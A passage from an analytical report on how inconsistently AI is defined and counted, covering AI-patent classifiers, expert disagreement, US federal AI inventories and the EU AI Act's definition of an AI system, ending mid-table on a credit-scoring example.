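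A 50 percent threshold is much less strict in the update than in the 2021 dataset, and no single adjustment works for every year. Even when the two versions give the same total, the documents counted are not all the same.

When the two sets of models disagree about a document, their scores are often far apart. For machine learning, in 42 percent of the disagreements one model gives a score of at least 0.9 and the other a score of 0.1 or less. For speech, the figure is 48 percent. Both scores are close to 0.5 in only about 1 percent of the disagreements or less, depending on the part of AI. A small change of threshold would settle few of these disagreements. A high score also doesn't mean that a patent is an easy case under the definition, since a different model may score the same patent close to 0.

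### Experts disagree too

The counts may differ because of the software, even if people who know the field would apply the definition consistently. Toole and colleagues checked whether they do before using examiners' verdicts to test the models. Two experienced patent examiners from a group of four read each document, and when they disagreed on whether it was AI overall, a fifth decided. The 368 documents were drawn at random from nearly the whole patent record, leaving out only the models' positive and negative examples.

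| Verdict of the two examiners | Documents |
|---|---|
| Both said AI | 31 |
| They disagreed | 84 |
| Both said not AI | 253 |

The fifth examiner decided that 9 of the 84 disputed documents were AI, which brought the total to 40. A stricter examiner who rejected all 84 would have left the total at 31, or 8 percent of the sample. A more generous one who accepted them all would have raised it to 115, or 31 percent. These are extremes, but they come from one definition and one set of documents, and they are further apart than the lowest and highest results of the four methods, 3 and 17 percent.

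If we treat the final verdicts as correct, the examiners had a precision of 34.8 percent and a recall of 81.6 percent, according to Toole and colleagues. This calculation is a little unfair to the examiners because it counts a document once if they agreed but twice if they disagreed, which gives extra weight to their mistakes. If we count every examiner's verdict once, recall rises to 89 percent and precision to 49 percent, since 71 of their 146 AI labels matched the final verdict.

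Toole and colleagues also used the same sample for a rough check of two of the four methods. Their recreation of WIPO's search labelled only six of the 368 documents as AI, four of them correctly. Their version of Cockburn's search, which looks for keywords only in titles, labelled none as AI. But the examiners applied the patent office's broad definition, so these results partly reflect how far the two methods' concepts of AI differ from the office's.

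Students at Florida International University agreed much better than the examiners did. Islam Erana and Finlayson (2024), in *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*, measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students scored 0.806, which is very high, on documents a model had selected for being close to the boundary. The examiners' figures give a kappa of only about 0.28. They agreed on 77 percent of the documents, but they labelled most of them as not AI, so chance alone would have produced agreement on 68 percent.

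This is good evidence that people can apply the definition consistently, at least in some conditions. The students all worked in one laboratory and had done AI research for at least two years, so they may have read the definition the same way. That reading wouldn't necessarily be right, and students in another laboratory might have agreed just as well on a different boundary. Pairolero and colleagues leave open whether the remedy is a better definition or better instructions for the people who apply it.

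The reviewers who checked the update don't seem to have had a common standard. In a second check, three reviewers each read 100 documents that the update labels AI and the 2021 dataset doesn't. One reviewer accepted 20 percent of the labels, another accepted 59 percent, and the overall rate was 39 percent. Each reviewer saw different documents, so these figures don't directly measure disagreement. But the team drew the documents at random, and reviewers with the same standard would usually have ended up within about ten points of 39 percent. The lowest and highest rates are each about 20 points away, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

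The count depends heavily on which reviewer's standard we use. If the rates hold for all 1.1 million documents that only the update labels as AI, about 220,000 are AI by the strictest reviewer's standard and about 660,000 by the most generous reviewer's.

### Planning or ordinary data processing?

Pairolero and colleagues suggest that the reviewers differed partly because the definition gives no clear point at which programmed logic becomes AI. Many patents describe a device that receives data, processes it with programmed logic, and uses the result. The problem is worst for planning and control, because a machine that uses data to decide what to do next could be said to have a plan and a goal.

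To illustrate this part of the definition, *AI Patents in the United States and China* uses a patent on cooling a computer processor. A controller checks the current levels of cooling and fan power, applies fuzzy rules (rules that work with degrees, such as "fairly high", rather than exact cut-offs), and sets a new level of cooling. A household thermostat also takes a reading and acts to reach a goal, but few people would call it AI. The main difference seems to be the fuzzy logic, but the study lists that under machine learning. It describes planning as reasoning about the effects of actions and searching through possible plans, and the patent's abstract mentions neither. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether to include this patent, because it pursues a goal but doesn't search for a plan.

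The examiners had the same trouble. Toole and colleagues report 41 documents that both examiners placed in planning and control and 175 on which they disagreed. For machine learning the figures were 86 and 94. (These totals are larger than 368, so they probably include some of the other documents the examiners read.)

Examiners agreed least on planning and control, which was also the largest of the eight parts. It included 61 percent of all the documents that the first models labelled as AI, so it strongly affected the overall count.

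AI hardware raises a similar difficulty. The definition covers hardware designed to run AI software, but a faster general-purpose chip speeds up AI and other software alike. Pairolero and colleagues give the example of quantum computers, which might make AI training faster but could also run algorithms for cryptography. Patents on AI software make hardware harder to classify, because they often describe the ordinary computer that the software runs on.

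### High precision on clear cases

A newer classifier appears to have solved most of these problems. *AI Patents in the United States and China*, from April 2026, reports a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent for its classifier, compared with 40.5 and 37.5 percent for the patent office's first models. The researchers took a language model for patents and trained it further on the office's positive and negative examples.

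The two precision figures come from different kinds of test. The researchers set aside a fifth of the examples, mostly clear cases, and measured the 97.0 percent on those. The 40.5 percent comes from the 368 random documents, which also include difficult patents.

The first models also did well on clear cases. The machine learning model labelled 922 of its 959 positive examples as AI, and only 57 of its 15,000 negative ones, a precision of 94 percent. This figure is inflated because the model had learned from those same documents, but it suggests that much of the gap between 40.5 and 97.0 percent comes from the choice of test documents. For the 2023 update, the office held back some of its training data for testing, including documents near the boundary, and the precision for machine learning was 83 percent.

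The 2026 study has other evidence that its classifier is an improvement. It compares the patents that only the new classifier labels as AI with those that only the office's dataset does. The first group has closer citation links to the patents that both label as AI, and in most parts of AI its vocabulary is closer too. This makes it more likely that the new classifier's extra patents are AI in the usual sense, but it doesn't show how often the classifier's label would match an examiner's for a patent picked at random.

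This classifier labeled 48,197 of the 227,499 patents granted in the United States in 2023 as AI patents, or 21.2 percent. The count uses only seven of the eight parts because there were too few examples of evolutionary computation to train a reliable model. The share is higher than the older USPTO method's 16.6 percent for 2019, but we can't treat the difference as four years of growth because the classifier also changed. The new classifier's figure for 2014, 15 percent, is a fairer comparison.

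### The same search, years later

A rule that refers to outside categories can also stop working when those categories change. The patent office found positive examples for its first models with searches that used the classification codes of December 2018. Pairolero and colleagues couldn't simply rerun those searches to find examples from 2019 to 2023, because the classification authorities had retired many of the CPC codes for AI and created new ones. The team wrote new searches on the same principle but found it hard to keep the same scope.

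Such changes can affect old patents too. Some databases show the codes a patent had when it came out, and others show the latest ones, so the same search can find different patents depending on the database. When Toole and colleagues repeated Cockburn's search for patents from 1990 to 2014, they found 15,004, about 10 percent more than the original 13,615. They had to adapt the search to the patent office's own search tool, so later changes to the codes may explain only part of the increase.

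Applicants also often rewrite their claims to answer an examiner's objections, which changes some of the text the models use as input. The published application and the granted patent could therefore get different labels, even though they describe the same invention.

Some researchers, including Wu and colleagues, plan for such changes. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) combines CPC codes with a list of keywords, both designed to be easy to update as new kinds of AI appear.

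Regular updates help a method recognise new kinds of AI, but they can also change how it classifies old patents. Researchers who want to compare years need one version that stays the same, or at least a record of what changed. The patent office partly meets this need by publishing the raw scores and labels for several thresholds, so users can choose their own. But no threshold will reproduce the 2021 dataset's labels, because the update gives some of the same documents completely different scores.

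## Whether the patent result carries over to regulated systems

The patent studies matter for law only if software products are as hard to sort into AI and not-AI as patents are. The argument that they are starts with four reasonable methods for finding AI patents, which agreed on only 1.4 percent of the patents that any of them found. A legislature that defines AI has to choose among ideas of AI similar to those behind the methods. The patent evidence suggests that another legislature that chose differently would regulate largely different systems.

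This argument concerns differences between definitions. Whether one definition can be fixed once depends instead on what happens to its coverage after enactment. The patent office provides better evidence on that point, because its labels changed although its definition did not.

### Patents are not products

Regulators have to deal with products rather than the inventions described in patents. One phone may use thousands of patented inventions, and plenty of software uses none. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only a segment of the AI ecosystem. The patent office's newer models also use only the abstract and claims, whereas a supervisory authority may be able to demand technical documents, question the developers and run the product. This extra evidence should make products easier to classify. But the text of a granted patent rarely changes, while developers can update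 a product every week, so a program that follows fixed rules in March may contain a trained model by June.

The four methods also suit different research purposes. Suppose three people list the Londoners in a large company, one by birthplace, one by home address and one by place of work. The lists might share few names, but a local tax on Londoners could still work because the law would define which kind it covered. Similarly, no legislature would regulate software because its patent cites an AI paper. The 1.4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much legal definitions would disagree. This objection doesn't explain the examiners' disagreements, though, since they read the same documents for the same purpose with the same definition.

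Courts can also settle disputes over a legal definition, whereas nobody has that authority over how AI patents are counted. But most companies have to classify their products without a court ruling.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on patents. If readers can't agree whether a patented controller for a cooling fan is AI, they will probably also disagree about the fan sold in shops. More documents about the fan won't show where programmed logic becomes AI. New techniques and vocabulary reach products as well as patents.

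### What a legislature can settle by choosing

AI patent counts vary because of the concept of AI used, the threshold, human judgement and time. A legislature can largely remove the first cause by adopting one definition, at least within a single law, but definitions still differ between laws. *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, lists six definitions of AI from within the federal government. Two come from statutes that Congress passed about two years apart. GAO's own usage also varies, since the report describes AI as computing systems that "learn" to improve their performance but counts tax preparation software as first-wave AI, although such software follows rules that people have programmed.

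A legislature can remove the variation that comes from the choice of threshold only if it has something to measure. The patent office could choose 0.5 or 0.86 because its models produce scores. Legal definitions of AI mostly use words of degree. One part of the definition in a US defence act for 2019 covers systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight", and somebody has to decide how much oversight is significant. Lawmakers can replace such words with a number, but then they are regulating whatever the number measures, which may not be AI.

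Whatever the legislature chooses, applying the definition will still require human judgement. Examples and training can reduce disagreement, as the high agreement among the students who labelled patents suggests. Giving every decision to one authority would make the results more consistent, but a company would still have to guess the authority's view while designing its product.

The passage of time also remains a problem for legal definitions. A legislature can avoid one of its effects by not tying the definition to an outside list that others may revise, such as patent codes, but it can't stop developers from building things the drafters never considered.

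### What researchers call AI

People disagree about whether some real technologies are AI, as they do about patents. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers whether each of six technologies was based on AI. The researchers saw pictures and descriptions but no definition, and answered on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The last column below, calculated from their answers, shows the probability that if two researchers are picked at random, one agrees and the other doesn't. This is about 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of researchers who agree.

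| Technology | Researchers who agreed it was AI | Chance that two would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% | 13% |
| Automated licence plate readers | 80% | 32% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% | 38% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% | 48% |
| Infrared camera | 11% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0% | 0% |

Krafft and colleagues see a large degree of consensus on everything except the Roomba. That is a fair description of what most researchers think. It is less helpful to a company that sells plate readers, which may have to convince one particular official, when even two AI researchers would give different answers about a third of the time. Officials might also disagree with the researchers. In earlier work in Seattle, some of the same team found that government employees did not regard plate readers or the photo software as AI.

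This survey measures disagreement about the word "AI". A statutory definition might reduce that disagreement by specifying what to look for, or add to it by introducing new words to argue about. The survey also dates from 2019 and covered only six technologies, which is too few to estimate how common borderline systems are.

Krafft and colleagues then compared researchers' definitions with those in policy documents. In a second survey, about two thirds of 86 researchers preferred definitions based on how well a system reasons or achieves its goals, rather than on its resemblance to people. The team also read 40 policy documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title, from governments, companies and other organisations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57 percent emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour.

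This is a difference of concept, which lawmakers can remove by choosing one concept, and some have since done so. Krafft and colleagues recommended an OECD definition, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses almost the same sentence. In addition, many of the documents in the sample were ethical guidelines, where an exact definition matters less than in a statute.

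### Applying the EU's definition at work

A closer test of a legal definition is to give it to the people who have to apply it. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, did this with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They used a web tool that turns the classification rules of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, into a series of questions. Eleven employees worked through the questions while at least two researchers watched, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

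Each of the eleven users brought a real project. One automated the heating and ventilation of buildings, another looked for fights in video from train carriages, and another was a chatbot that answered staff questions about cybersecurity. The tool paraphrased the Act's definition, and users had to judge whether their system generates outputs from input data, makes decisions with some autonomy, and infers its responses instead of following only fixed rules. They often found it hard to tell whether their system qualified.

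Here the doubt, if not disagreement, is about the statutory definition of "AI system". Some users had trouble with it even though they knew the projects well and the company already regarded them as uses of AI. But this evidence comes from the researchers' notes on eleven sessions, and the researchers don't report how many users had trouble or how many reached the wrong answer. The sessions also took place before February 2025, when the European Commission published guidelines on the definition. Schnitzer and colleagues think the guidelines help but leave some uncertainty.

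The same users had trouble with risk class, the Act's grading of systems by the harm they could do. "Safety component" was particularly difficult, partly because the EU's law on machinery defines the term differently. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several users thought about how somebody could misuse their system rather than what it was for, and often classified it wrongly as a result. Half of the ten who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident applying the rules by themselves with the tool's help. Among the 67 who worked alone, definitions and examples were the most popular kinds of help.

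A larger experiment could measure how often people disagree. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran one in which more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications of AI systems using four frameworks. It then compared how consistent and accurate the classifications were under each framework. A legislature could test a draft definition the same way before enacting it, provided the sample included ordinary software as well as obvious AI.

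### Sorting systems by risk

Most studies that sort real systems under the EU AI Act sort them by risk class. The best known is *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. The study classified 106 systems from a public library of AI applications under the drafts of the Act, which was still being negotiated.

| Risk class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
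| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Unclear whether high-risk | 42 | 40% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |

High-risk systems make up between 18 and 58 percent of the sample, depending on how the unclear cases are classified. The Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent. Systems in some business functions were easy to classify. Nine of the ten in human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk. But seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear.

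The doubts that appliedAI lists concern the terms that set the risk class, not the term AI. For example, it was unclear whether "critical infrastructure" had a European or a national meaning, and when a bank that looks for money laundering is acting on behalf of the police. The first step was to check whether each system met the Act's definition of AI. All 106 systems ended up in one of the four rows above, so none was excluded at that step. This is only weak evidence that the definition works well, because the library contained only systems that somebody had already called AI.

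The 42 unclear cases record the doubts of appliedAI's own assessors about short public descriptions, not how often people disagree. A provider would know much more about its system. In discussions with appliedAI, European institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk. appliedAI also has partner companies that would have to pay for compliance, so it had some reason to stress the uncertainty.

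Legislators can remove some of these doubts by changing the text. One system in the sample learns the normal behaviour of an energy organisation's computer network and raises an alarm when something unusual happens. Assuming that the organisation helps to supply electricity, appliedAI classified the system as high-risk under the Commission's draft because it would protect critical infrastructure. A later draft from the Council, where the EU's national governments negotiate, excluded components used solely for cybersecurity, so the system would not be high-risk under that text.

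Later collections are larger. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) contains 641 systems, and the institute has also used a language model to sort 628 German AI startups by their highest-risk use. Both again start from systems or companies already labeled as AI, so neither is a good test of which systems count as AI.

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified the same two real systems. All five considered a hiring tool high-risk. The other system was a segmentation tool, which divides its input into parts or groups. Three experts considered it high-risk, one considered it prohibited, and one couldn't tell. This disagreement is serious because a provider may sell a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements but may not sell a prohibited one. Two of the experts commented that the documentation didn't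 support the rule on biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily features) that had decided the tool's risk level, so better documentation might have reduced the disagreement. Two systems are too few to show how common such disagreements are.

### Federal lists of AI uses

The US government has applied definitions of AI on a larger scale. An executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI, except those that were classified, sensitive, or related to research and development. In its 2023 report, GAO examined the lists that 20 agencies submitted for the 2022 fiscal year, which contained 1,241 uses in total. It found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 lists.

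Most of this was poor reporting. Thirteen agencies left out required details, such as a contact person. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" where the form asked for a stage of development, because none of the options seemed to fit.

Only a few of the errors concerned the meaning of AI. The State Department later removed 15 of its 71 entries because they were not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reports that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed by the Department of Homeland Security, a threat-modeling tool called Automated Scoring and Feedback, was not AI either. These 16 entries are about 1 percent of the total. The true share could well be higher, because these are only the mistakes agencies admitted to, and Homeland Security told GAO that it doesn't confirm whether the uses on its list are AI. The audit also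 didn't search for AI that agencies had failed to list.

The exclusion of research caused far more trouble than the definition of AI. Nine agencies listed 277 research and development uses that they should have left out, 22 percent of all entries. USAID, the foreign aid agency, called this a staff oversight. The State Department said it had expected its research projects to go into use later.

NASA's figures show how much such an exclusion can matter. The agency listed 390 AI uses for 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that officials at NASA and the Department of Energy attributed a fall in their 2024 totals to a clearer definition of research and development in the reporting guidance. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the later rise to changes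 in reporting, including the addition of research uses, and said there had been no major change in the agency's actual use of AI. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase in disclosed AI uses in 2025.

Even the growth rate depends on which 2024 total is the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent, from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611 in the 2025 inventory, but FedScoop gives the 2024 total as 2,133.

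Risk classification in the 2025 inventory is also disputed. Agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses, meaning those where AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. They reported 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then judged not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it would be much easier to tell whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler's test is clearer but would cover more systems, including some with little influence on the outcome. The agencies had a reason to prefer the narrower reading, since a high-impact label brings extra work.

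### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Even when nobody is trying to avoid a duty, a small change in wording can greatly change how much AI use people report. From September 2023 the US Census Bureau regularly asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the question to ask about AI in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share answering yes then rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. Over the next six months it stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI use was also growing, but much too slowly to explain the jump.

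This comes from the survey's wording, not from disagreement about what "AI" means. The old question left out companies that used AI only for marketing or accounting, however they understood the term. A scope clause in a law can have the same effect. A law on AI "in producing goods or services" would leave out marketing and accounting uses even if it defined AI perfectly.

The meaning of "AI" may account for part of another gap, between the predicted and reported shares of American companies using AI. The EU's survey of businesses names eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and asks whether a company uses any of them for any purpose, instead of relying on one general question. Across Europe, the share of companies that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed's economists used this pattern and an American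 production figure of about 7 percent in early 2025 to predict that 34 percent of American companies would report using AI for any purpose, but only half that share did so when asked the new question.

The economists suggest that some companies may not think of their software as AI until a survey names the technology. Two special editions of the American survey support this. One asked about more technologies and the other about more business functions, and both found higher use. A company that doesn't recognise its software as AI in a survey may also fail to notice that an AI law applies to it.

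## How the EU AI Act's definition works, part by part

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system in one sentence. Apart from separate rules on general-purpose models, the Act's duties apply to AI systems, so software that doesn't meet the definition is largely exempt. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The last column below follows the Commission's interpretation.

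| Element | Words of Article 3(1) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Anything that doesn't compute |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
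| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Software that only follows rules people wrote, and "basic data processing" |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Very little |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Very little |

### One element does the sorting

Most of these elements describe AI systems without separating them from other software. "Machine-based" covers any computer, including quantum and biological ones. It does exclude sundials, which would count as AI under the definitions used by a quarter of the jurisdictions in Weitzel's survey.

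The definition requires "varying levels" of autonomy, and the Commission accepts a low level. A program that produces a result by itself after someone types in data has enough autonomy, which would include most payroll software. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, point out that this is closer to automation than to what AI researchers usually mean by autonomy, which is that a system relies on its own experience rather than on its designer's knowledge. The Commission also writes that the output must not be "explicitly and exactly specified by a human". If that phrase excludes software that follows human-written rules, then the autonomy test is much the same as the inference test.

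The Act says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may keep learning while people use it. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after its release can still qualify, and the legislature could delete the phrase without changing what the Act covers. The system's objectives can be implicit, so a lawyer can work them out from what the system does. It is hard to think of useful software that has no objectives.

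The last two elements aren't much stricter. The words "such as" leave the list of outputs open, and the Commission acknowledges that ordinary software has produced predictions for decades. The "virtual" environments a system can influence include data flows and other software.

That leaves "infers", which the Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition". Poretschkin and Naeven cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker for the same conclusion, that conventional software can satisfy the rest of the definition.

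The word "infer" has several established meanings. In everyday English, it means to draw a conclusion from known facts. Statisticians use it to mean drawing conclusions about a whole population from a sample. Machine learning engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model on new data, as when a spam filter checks today's email.

Article 3(1) doesn't choose between these meanings, but Recital 12 gives some help. (Recitals are the introductory passages of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret its provisions, but they impose no duties themselves.) Recital 12 describes the capability to infer as covering both the process of obtaining outputs and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. The Commission concludes that "infers how to generate outputs" refers mainly to the time when developers build the system. On this reading, the phrase concerns where the system's method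 came from rather than what the system does when somebody uses it.

Poretschkin and Naeven give a more exact test. A system infers if data at least partly shaped how it turns inputs into outputs, but not if developers specified this completely in advance. They add that the Act doesn't specify how much the data must contribute.

A system can also qualify without learning from data. Recital 12 mentions "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which work from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which reasons from a patient's symptoms using rules that doctors supplied. Ordinary programs also apply rules that people supplied, so this makes the boundary between them and AI systems harder to find. Patent examiners had the same difficulty with planning and control.

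### From a list of techniques to one verb

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had a more concrete test. It defined an AI system as software that was built with at least one technique listed in an annex and could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

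Poretschkin and Naeven report that the main criticism of the proposed definition was that it would have covered a lot of conventional software. For example, a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction, and a route planner searches for the shortest path and recommends it. Both would have counted as AI systems under the proposal's wording.

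Other critics worried that the list would be too narrow because it might leave out techniques nobody had invented yet. They doubted that the Commission could update it fast enough.

The Council's text of December 2022 removed the annex. Its definition required a system to infer how to achieve its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Statistical approaches were no longer a separate group, but the law could still cover them. Two new recitals explained the remaining groups, and one recital named logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as a machine learning technique.

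The European Parliament's text of June 2023 borrowed from the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. The text described an AI system as a machine-based system, with varying levels of autonomy, that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It mentioned neither techniques nor inference, and without a verb like "infers", almost all software would have met the definition.

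In November 2023, while the two institutions were still negotiating, the OECD revised its definition. Objectives no longer had to be "human-defined" but could be explicit or implicit. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Under the new definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The negotiators reached a political agreement in December and used almost the same wording.

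| Text | Techniques | Must the system infer? | Position of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Annexed list of three groups | No | Covered, as a statistical approach |
| Council, 2022 | Two groups, in the definition itself | Yes | Covered, according to a recital |
| Parliament, 2023 | None | No | Covered, like most software |
| OECD, November 2023 | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
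| Final Act, 2024 | Two groups, in a recital only | Yes | Not mentioned |

The OECD's text also explains why two of the Act's seven elements, autonomy and adaptiveness, exclude so little. The OECD put them in a separate sentence, where it noted that AI systems differ in how much of each they have. The EU's negotiators moved both into the main definition, where they look like requirements.

To answer the objection about ordinary software, the final text includes "infers" in the legal definition, and recital 12 adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". This excludes the ordinary spreadsheet and probably the route planner. One advantage of the annex was that a bank could look up "statistical approaches" and know at once that its regression model was covered. After three years of negotiation, the definition was narrower, but the bank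 could no longer tell whether its model was covered.

### What the Commission puts outside the definition

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the definition. The Commission published them on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed about whether the law should cover logistic regression in credit scoring. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025.

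The Commission's guidelines on the definition aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no complete list of what it covers or excludes is possible, but it describes four kinds of system that it considers outside the definition.

| Kind of system | Examples | The Commission's reason |
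|---|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates satellite bandwidth | They can infer, but only in a narrow way that doesn't go beyond basic data processing |
| Basic data processing | A customer database that sorts and filters; a dashboard of sales figures | They follow fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling |
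| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and rates positions with a fixed formula | They apply predefined rules and don't learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule could perform as well |

The second group is easy to reconcile with the Act because recital 12 already excludes the same systems. The other three are harder to reconcile, and the Commission itself describes some systems in the first group as using machine learning.

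### Do the exclusions fit the Act?

The day after publication, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the first exclusion contradicts the Act. According to recital 12, a system's capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing", so any system that can infer does more than basic data processing. Yet the Commission describes systems that can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven make the same objection.

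The objection seems logically right. The Commission could have argued that these systems don't infer in the Act's sense, which would at least have been consistent with the recital. Instead it conceded that they do infer and excluded them anyway, even though inference is the one element of the definition that separates AI systems from other software.

The Commission treats the fact that people have used a system "in consolidated manner for many years" as one sign that it is only basic data processing. ICCL replies that a system's age should be irrelevant. Linklaters thinks the phrase echoes the old idea that AI is whatever computers still can't do, and doesn't consider it a principled way to draw the line. If courts relied on age, a definition that is supposed to last would gradually stop covering familiar techniques, even though its wording and the courts' reading of it had stayed the same.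 Researchers were already building neural networks in the 1950s, so it isn't clear why the same argument wouldn't exclude those too.

The Commission's reason for excluding simple prediction systems is even stranger. It concedes that they may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Taken literally, this would exclude a neural network trained so badly that it predicts no better than an average. Like the self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians, the network would escape regulation because it works badly. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since its examples are all averages and other trivial estimates.

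The guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that make something AI. Yet the Commission excludes a kind of chess program that searches through possible moves and rates positions with a formula in which its makers have encoded their knowledge of chess. Much the same description could fit the medical expert system, which the Commission counts as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's commentary, finds no obvious logic behind the choice of examples and traces the confusion to recital 12, which is unclear about human-written rules. Another legal blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), objects that the Commission sorts systems by processing technique although their basic computing operations are not inherently different.

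In the Commission's defence, under Recital 12 it is supposed to separate AI from "simpler traditional software systems", and it can't do that by counting every use of data as inference. To a statistician, an average is the simplest possible regression, one with no inputs. If fitting any number to data counted as inference, software that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average would be an AI system, and critics of the 2021 proposal could repeat their complaint. The Commission has to draw the line somewhere between the average and the neural network, and any choice would look somewhat arbitrary. But the reasons it gave are poor, because neither age nor performance has anything to do with whether a system infers.

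In most cases, misjudging whether software is an AI system would have no consequences, because the Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any duties under the Act. Credit scoring is an exception, because the Act lists it as a high-risk use when the applicant is a person rather than a company. If a lender's scoring software is an AI system, the lender will generally owe the Act's heavier duties; otherwise it will owe none of them.

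### One credit score, made three ways

A credit score sums up how likely somebody is to repay a loan. Many lenders calculate it with a scorecard, a table that awards points for facts about the applicant. Poretschkin and Naeven give this example, which shows two of the facts a lender might use:

| Monthly income | Points | Payments 30 to 59 days late | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not known | 2 | None | 8 |
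| Up to 3,000 | −4 | One | −13 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | −3 | Two or more | −29 |
| 5,000 to 7,000 | 0 | | |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | 3 | | |
| Over 10,000 | 5 | | |

Someone who earns 4,000 a month and has paid late once gets −3 − 13 = −16 points. Someone who earns 8,000 and has always paid on time gets 3 + 8 = 11. The researchers scale their scorecards so that 20 extra points double the odds that a borrower will not default. The second borrower's 27-point lead therefore makes those odds about two and a half times as good, other things being equal.

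Nothing in the table shows who or what chose the numbers. An experienced credit manager might have written them all down by hand. Or they might come from logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default with this formula:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each w is that fact's weight. A person chooses the formula and which facts to use. A computer then finds the weights and the value of b that best fit the records of past borrowers, and the lender converts the result into points.

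A third lender might use a neural network, which passes the facts through layers of intermediate calculations and can't be written down as a short table of points. Training sets all the weights in those layers, so the data also determine which combinations of facts the network uses, whereas a person chooses them in ordinary logistic regression.

Here is how the three scores fare under Article 3(1), assuming that a computer does the adding up in the first case:

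| Element | Points written by hand | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
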